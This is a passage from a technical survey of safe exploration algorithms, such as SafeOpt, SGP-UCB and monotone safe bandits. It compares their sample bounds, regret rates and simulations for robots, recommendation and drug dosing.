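A place is worth measuring if its interval is at least ε wide, and the agent can choose any such place. SafeOpt's proof requires the agent to choose the widest interval, which may be on the other side of the map. Each measurement of an interval at least ε wide uses up part of the limited information that the safety function contains, so the agent eventually runs out of places worth measuring. The limit on the number of these measurements doesn't depend on the size of a grid, whereas the limit in the 2017 theorem for level sets grows with the number of grid pairs that the agent could certify.

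The proof that the robot doesn't stall early uses the edge of the certified set, where the pessimistic bound equals the threshold. Once the interval at every point the robot can reach is narrower than ε, the optimistic bound at the edge is less than ε above the threshold. Any route to a new area must cross the edge, so no such route keeps a safety margin of ε throughout.

This argument requires the robot to be able to approach the edge and turn back. Prajapat and colleagues give the example of a pendulum that can rotate in only one direction. It would have to come close to an obstacle to detect it, and by then it couldn't avoid a collision. Exploration therefore stalls well before the obstacle, regardless of the confidence bounds. The theorem excludes such systems, but it covers cars, wheeled robots and drones.

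In a more efficient version, the robot only checks after each measurement that it could still drive home, then plans its next measurement from where it is. In 40 simulated runs over ten random maps, both versions explored the whole reachable area without entering an unsafe state, and the one without return trips finished sooner. These were favourable conditions. The researchers drew the maps from a Gaussian process, used very little measurement noise, and extended the intervals only 1.7 standard deviations from the mean instead of the distance the theorem requires.

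*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) studies the reverse problem. The robot knows its constraints but not its dynamics, as in the work on regions of attraction. It accepts only plans that are safe under every model consistent with the data, and among these it looks for one that would reach an informative state under at least one of the models. If the robot follows the predicted path, it gets the measurement it planned for. If it ends up elsewhere, the deviation shows that the model behind the prediction was wrong. The robot never needs to be reset to a starting position.

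The theorem concerns policies instead of states. In finite time and with high probability, the robot certifies every policy that is truly safe with a margin of ε and can be reached from its initial safe policies by a continuous path of safe policies. Prajapat and colleagues note that no agent can discover a disconnected group of policies by using only safe ones, so unsafe gaps limit this method as they limit SafeOpt. The minimum ε depends on the strength of random disturbances, and without them ε can be arbitrarily small.

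With planned paths, unlike level sets, a badly known state blocks only the plans that pass through it, and the robot can go around. But the planner has to solve a difficult optimisation problem repeatedly while the robot moves, and the robot can explore only as far as a round trip of the permitted length allows.

### When random disturbances narrow the way

In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) study a system with random disturbances. Their agent starts with no model of the system and only one control known to be safe, then certifies a set of controls. At each moment of a trial, the system must be in the safe region with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is now the accepted risk. The trial must also be likely to end where the agent can reset the system.

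They ran 1,000 rounds on a simulated vehicle that crosses a patch of turbulence, at different levels of accepted risk. Afterwards they compared the agent's safety predictions with the true probabilities for randomly chosen controls.

| Accepted risk | Mean squared error of predicted safety |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.70 |
| 30% | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.37 |
| no limit | 0.002 |

Far from its data, the agent's estimate falls back towards a safety probability of zero. An error of 0.70 therefore suggests that the strictest agent never explored most of the controls, many of which were safe. Brogat-Motte and colleagues explain that controls whose safety is close to the limit act as bottlenecks, because the agent needs very accurate estimates to get past them. This slows exploration and may stop it, even when the safe controls beyond are connected to the first control.

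Their theorem guarantees that exploration ends and that the estimates are accurate within the certified set, but it doesn't determine how large the set will be, so an agent that stalled at the first bottleneck would satisfy it. The safety condition applies to each moment separately, so the chance of leaving the safe region at some point during a trial can be greater than ε.

### Growth that levels off

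In industry, engineers often have a linear model that is accurate near the normal operating point. In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026) start from such a model, use a Gaussian process to learn what it leaves out, and take a quadratic Lyapunov function v from a linear controller. A state passes if at least one permitted input makes v decrease at a required rate under the worst plausible model error. The agent can choose a different input in each state, so it isn't tied to one fixed controller.

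In a simulation with two state variables, the certified set grew by 27.7 per cent over twelve iterations, and the system never violated a constraint.

| Iteration | Data points | Size of certified set | Test points inside the 95% intervals | Average standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3,993 | 37% | 0.177 |
| 3 | 700 | 3,900 | 37% | 0.177 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 4,958 | 100% | 0.117 |
| 5 | 1,300 | 5,092 | 100% | 0.117 |
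| 8 | 2,200 | 5,132 | 100% | 0.084 |
| 12 | 3,400 | 5,098 | 100% | 0.052 |

Nearly all the growth came at the fourth iteration. The model's accuracy and uncertainty stayed the same for the first three iterations and then improved abruptly, which suggests that the researchers refitted the model only every third iteration. If so, the early pause was due to their refitting schedule rather than a shortage of data.

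The first certified set is also a doubtful baseline. Intervals that should have contained 95 per cent of the test points contained only 37 per cent, so the agent was overconfident when it certified those states. With well-calibrated intervals, the set would probably have started smaller and grown by more than 27.7 per cent. Tonini and colleagues acknowledge that safety depends on calibration and recommend checking it regularly.

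The certificate also has a gap because the paper defines the certified set state by state, which does not guarantee its conclusion that the system will stay inside the set. In the worked example with v = |x|, a state at 0.4 passes and moves to about 0.2, which fails. A decrease in v keeps the system in the set only if the whole level set passes or a known seed covers the failing centre.

From the fifth iteration to the twelfth, the average standard deviation fell by more than half, but the certified set grew only from 5,092 to 5,098. Wide confidence bounds can't explain such a long halt, and more data of the same kind probably wouldn't end it. The quadratic level sets, the required rate of decrease or the limits on the input could each be responsible. Part of the limit must be physical, because the simulated system contains a force that grows with the square of the velocity and exceeds any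 bounded input at high enough speeds. Telling a stall from a finished exploration requires comparing the certified set with the largest set that the permitted inputs can keep the system in, which is possible in a simulation but not on a plant with unknown dynamics.

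## How much slower safe exploration learns

An agent that may try only certified options can lose in three ways. It needs more trials to reach a given option, it earns less reward in the meantime, and it may end with a worse option because it never certifies the best one. Researchers usually express lost reward as regret, the total amount by which an agent's trials fall short of a benchmark:

R_T = Σₜ (r* − r(xₜ))

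Here T is the number of trials, r(xₜ) is the true reward of the option tried in trial t, and r* is the reward of the benchmark option. The result depends heavily on the choice of benchmark.

### One run, four benchmarks

In the running example, f(x) = 1 − x, the options run from 0 to 2, and L is overstated at 10. The reward is x, the noise is 0.1, β is 2, and every average equals the true value. An agent that always measures the end of its certified set needs 13 trials to certify option 0.45, the last one reachable at accuracy 0.1. If it then stays there, it earns 42.5 in its first 100 trials.

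| Benchmark | Best option | Regret over 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Global optimum, safe or not | 2.00 | 157.5 |
| Best safe option | 1.00 | 57.5 |
| Best option with a safety margin of at least 0.1 | 0.90 | 47.5 |
| Best option reachable at accuracy 0.1 | 0.45 | 2.5 |

The agent first tries option 0.45 on trial 14, although it could have started there if it had known the option was safe. That delay reduces its total reward by 2.5. Staying at 0.45 instead of choosing option 1 reduces it by another 55, and this loss grows with every further trial.

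In their synthetic tests, Sui and colleagues measured regret by comparing the best trial so far with the best option reachable with perfect measurements. The best reachable option in this example is 0.55, so the agent's regret stays at 0.10 from trial 14 onwards instead of adding up. An agent that ignores safety can have negative regret by this measure. Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, prevent this by counting regret as zero for any trial that beats the best safe option and adding up constraint violations separately, so a high reward from an unsafe option can't make up for a poor safe trial.

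### SafeOpt's sample bound

Sui and colleagues prove that SafeOpt comes within ε of the best reachable reward, with high probability, once the number of trials t satisfies

t ≥ C·β²·γ·(N + 1)/ε²

N is the number of options in R̄₀(S₀), the set an agent could reach with perfect measurements, and γ is the largest possible information gain. The constant C is 8/ln(1 + 1/σₙ²), which is 1.73 when the noise σₙ is 0.1 and 11.5 when it is 1.

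The formula follows from the earlier argument that each plateau lasts at most about Cβ²γ/ε² trials. In the worst case, the set grows by only one option after each plateau, so the agent has to wait that long again for every reachable option, which gives the factor N + 1.

With β and γ held fixed, doubling the reachable set from 20 options to 40 nearly doubles the bound, and halving ε quadruples it. The actual increases are somewhat larger because β and γ grow with the number of trials.

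In the running example with L = 2, N is 20. With a noise of 0.1, an accuracy of 0.1 and an information gain held at 5, the bound is about 72,800 trials for β = 2. With the original formula for β, a norm of 1 and δ = 0.05, it is about 760 billion trials. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) restates the bound with a newer formula for β, which lowers it to about 37,000 trials.

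These numbers don't predict how long a run will take. With β = 2, an agent that measures only the end of its certified set needs 10 trials to certify all 18 options reachable at that accuracy. Even trying each option 16 times, enough to narrow every interval to 0.1, would take only 288 trials.

Losalka and Scarlett (2023) make the same point in general terms in *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*. A simple scheme could repeat every certified option until its estimated value is accurate to within ε/2, expand the set, and then do the same for the new options. Apart from logarithmic factors, the scheme's bound contains neither β² nor γ, so it is better than SafeOpt's. They also object to the factor N. A finer grid on a line increases N but doesn't make the function harder to learn, since one accurate measurement can certify many neighbouring options.

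The bound guarantees that SafeOpt finishes, but measuring how much caution slows learning would require running a cautious algorithm and an unconstrained one on the same problem.

### The film and spinal tests

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt, SAFE-UCB and the unconstrained GP-UCB on real data. They gave each algorithm 300 trials per run and recorded how much of the reachable set it explored. They did this both with runs that ended at the first unsafe choice and with runs that continued after it.

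The film data contained about 100,000 ratings of 1,682 films by 943 people. The model represented each film and each user with 20 numbers and predicted ratings from them. The algorithms could recommend only films that the user had rated, so a true rating was always available.

When an unsafe choice ended the run, GP-UCB stopped considerably sooner than the two cautious algorithms, SafeOpt and SAFE-UCB. When runs could continue after an unsafe choice, GP-UCB tried nearly the whole reachable set, but the films it recommended had a lower average rating. SafeOpt and SAFE-UCB very rarely recommended a film below the threshold. Results on the spinal data were similar, and the average muscle response was clearly better with the cautious algorithms.

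Whether the safe or the unconstrained agent learns more therefore depends on the consequences of a failure. Ignoring safety shortens the exploration if the first painful stimulation makes a patient withdraw, but the unconstrained agent explores more if a failure only means a disappointing film.

Caution also raised the average reward in these tests, but only because reward and safety were the same function. Avoiding unsafe options therefore meant avoiding low rewards. Caution would not have this advantage with a robot controller whose fastest settings lie close to the unsafe ones.

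The tests are a poor measure of learning speed. All the algorithms soon found a top-rated film, since ratings are whole numbers from 1 to 5. An agent also had 300 trials, enough to try most options more than once, because an average user had rated only about 106 films and the spinal data contained 126 configurations.

### Regret under a linear constraint

Linear bandits are the setting where theorists have studied most closely how much caution slows learning. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses an option and receives a noisy reward, and its choice doesn't affect which options are available later. In the linear version, each option is a list of d numbers, and its reward and safety value are weighted sums of those numbers, with unknown weights.

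*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) splits a cautious agent's regret into two parts. The first is the usual regret from not knowing the rewards. The second, called the regret of safety, arises because the best option may not be in the certified set yet. The agent first tries random options from a small region that is certain to be safe, then chooses optimistically among all the options it can certify as safe.

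If the best option has a positive safety margin and the agent knows the margin's size, the first phase can be short. The agent needs only enough accuracy to certify that option, which takes a number of trials proportional to 1/margin², ignoring logarithmic factors. After that, it learns as fast as an unconstrained agent, and its regret grows like √T.

If the best option lies exactly on the safety boundary, any remaining estimation error prevents the learner from certifying it as safe. After T′ random trials, that error is proportional to 1/√T′, and each later trial may lose that much reward. The total loss over T trials is then roughly T′ + T/√T′, which is smallest when both T′ and the loss are about T^(2/3). Over a million trials, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000, so the average loss per trial is ten times as large as it would be at the √T rate, leaving constants aside.

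Amani and colleagues left open whether a better algorithm could avoid this. In their setting, the agent never measures safety directly and must infer it from the rewards. Later algorithms that receive safety measurements achieve √T even when the best option lies on the boundary. Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, obtained this rate for a related problem in which the agent also sees the full loss function after each trial. The best earlier result they knew of was T^(2/3), from an algorithm that explored first and exploited afterwards.

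A safe option in the interior makes the faster rate possible. Suppose the agent knows a safe option with margin Γ that earns Δ less than the best one, and its estimate of safety at the best option may be wrong by w. If it moves a fraction w/Γ of the way from the best option towards the known safe one, the margin rises by w, which covers the error, and the reward falls by wΔ/Γ. The error w shrinks roughly like 1/√t after t trials, and 1/√t adds up to about 2√T over T trials, so the total reward lost grows roughly like (Δ/Γ)√T.

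Including the ordinary cost of learning the rewards, Gangrade and Saligrama give the regret as √T, times a factor for the dimension, times

1 + Δ/Γ

With Δ = 0.5, the last factor is 2 if the known safe option has a margin of 0.5 and 11 if its margin is 0.05. Average regret per trial falls like 1/√T, so according to this bound, an agent that starts with the smaller margin needs about 30 times as many trials to reach the same average, even if it eventually finds the best option.

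### Regret with Gaussian processes

Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, proved the first regret bound for safe Gaussian-process bandits that grows more slowly than T. Their algorithm, SGP-UCB, also starts with random trials inside the seed set, then picks the option with the highest optimistic reward among those that pass the direct test. The benchmark doesn't depend on the seed set. It is the best option with a safety margin of at least ε.

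The first phase takes a number of trials proportional to β²/ε². If the best safe option lies on the boundary, a smaller ε brings the benchmark closer to it but lengthens this phase. Suppose that a margin of ε reduces the reward in every trial by an amount proportional to ε. The total loss is then roughly εT + 1/ε², and its minimum over ε again grows like T^(2/3).

The algorithm's benchmark does not depend on the seed set, but in return the seed set must be rich enough to reveal the whole safety function. For a linear function of d variables, d suitable options are enough. For the common squared-exponential kernel, the number needed grows like (d + ln(T/ε))^d. With 500 trials and an ε of 0.01, that is about 160 options in two dimensions and 48,000 in four, ignoring constants.

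Some kernels make even a very large seed set useless. Losalka and Scarlett consider a function f that is zero throughout a seed set covering most of the options. With a Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions, f could have a bump or a dip just outside the seed set without affecting any value inside it. An agent could not learn which one to expect from any number of trials in the seed set.

Amani and colleagues ran experiments with 100 random options in two dimensions, using 500 trials and 30 repetitions. With a large seed set, SGP-UCB had less regret than SafeOpt-MC and StageOpt, which couldn't reach the best option. StageOpt did well with a medium-sized seed set, and SGP-UCB did poorly with a small one. A version of SGP-UCB without the first phase had almost linear regret throughout, because it never expanded its certified set properly. SafeOpt-MC and StageOpt had to use the Lipschitz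 test, so some of SGP-UCB's advantage may come from its direct test rather than its way of exploring.

### Which costs are unavoidable

Sridharan and Yoo prove that some regret is unavoidable for any safe algorithm. Suppose an agent knows the safety function perfectly on a certified set, but every option outside the set is unsafe under at least one function consistent with that knowledge. If the best certified option is worse than the best safe option by c*, every algorithm that guarantees safety has a regret of at least c*·T over T rounds.

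In the example with L = 10, perfect measurements extend the certified set only to 0.55. The best safe option is 1, so c* is 0.45 and the regret is at least 45 over 100 trials. No choice of measurements can reduce this minimum, but if the agent knew enough to use L = 1, perfect measurements would let it certify option 1 and c* would be zero.

An uninformative seed set has the same effect. If the only seed in a linear problem is the option whose numbers are all zero, its safety value is the same whatever the unknown weights are, so the agent learns nothing however often it repeats the trial. If the seed set is a ball of radius b around zero, Sridharan and Yoo's regret bound is proportional to √T/b, so halving the radius doubles the bound.

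Where expansion is possible, the lower bounds are milder. Gangrade and Saligrama cite a proof that in safe linear bandits either the regret or the total constraint violation must grow at least like √T. The regret of an agent that never violates the constraint must therefore grow at least that fast. If total violations may grow like √T and the permitted options form a shape with flat sides, regret can grow as slowly as (ln T)². Over a million trials that is 191 instead of 1,000, again ignoring constants, so strict safety increases regret even when the agent finds the best option.

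They also cite a result showing that a strictly safe agent's regret must increase as the margin of its known safe option shrinks. Their own algorithm for soft constraints avoids the factor 1 + Δ/Γ by allowing some violations. It limits only the total size of the violations, so there could be many slight ones or a few severe ones. That may suit a power grid with spare capacity, but not a patient who could be injured by one bad trial.

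These results concern linear problems or agents that can't expand at all. They don't show that SafeOpt's factor N + 1 is necessary.

### When safety depends on one variable in a known direction

The safe set is much easier to expand if the agent knows which direction is more dangerous. For many drugs, toxicity rises with the dose, although nobody knows how fast for a given kind of patient. Losalka and Scarlett assume that the safety function is monotone in one such variable s, that s = 0 is safe for every combination x of the other variables, and that the agent can choose any value of s between 0 and 1. Here an option is safe if the function's value is at or below the limit h, so the cautious bound is the upper one.

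Every safe option is then reachable. If a dose is safe for a patient, every lower dose is too, so no unsafe gap separates that dose from zero.

The agent also no longer needs to identify expanders. For each x, the algorithm M-SafeUCB finds the highest s whose upper bound equals h, then tries the candidate with the greatest uncertainty. The true value at each candidate lies within one interval width of h. Once the widest of these intervals is narrow, the agent has located the entire safety boundary to that accuracy.

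This removes the factor N + 1, which arises because the count in SafeOpt's proof restarts whenever a new option enters with a wide interval. With monotonicity, the highest certified s for each x can only rise, so the final error is no larger than the average interval width over the whole run. The number of trials needed for accuracy ε is then proportional to β²γ/ε². Making the grid for x ten times finer in one dimension multiplies SafeOpt's bound by almost ten but leaves this one unchanged.

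Some of this gain comes from the seed set. The agent can start from a safe zero dose for every kind of patient, whereas SafeOpt may start from a single option.

Losalka and Scarlett simulated a drug trial in which toxicity was 1/(1 + e^(−5da)) for dose d and rescaled age a, with a limit of 0.9. The highest safe dose is 0.44 at age 1 and 0.22 at age 2. In five repetitions of 100 noise-free trials, M-SafeUCB and SafeOpt both stayed safe and found the boundary about equally well. M-SafeUCB tended to have less regret, and SafeOpt could take more than ten times as much computation. In practice, using monotonicity improved the guarantee and the computing time more than it reduced the number of trials needed.

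In that simulation, the most toxic permitted dose was also the most effective. But a drug combination may work best well below the toxicity limit, in which case exploring up to it would waste trials on poor treatments. Losalka and Scarlett (2024), in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, therefore let the agent discard any x that can't contain the best option and expand only where a better reward is still possible. The agent's regret against the best safe option grows more slowly than T.

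This guarantee requires the agent to know how fast the reward can rise with s and how slowly the safety function can rise. For example, if the safety function rises by at least 0.1 per unit of s and the agent's estimate of it may be off by 0.01, the boundary could be 0.1 further away than the agent can certify. If the reward can rise by 2 per unit of s, the agent loses up to 0.2 in reward per trial by stopping short. With a safety function that rises by at least 1 per unit, it loses at most 0.02 from the same error. Losalka and Scarlett argue that limits of this kind are unavoidable in general, so a drug whose toxicity barely changes near the safety limit remains hard to dose well even though every safe dose is reachable.
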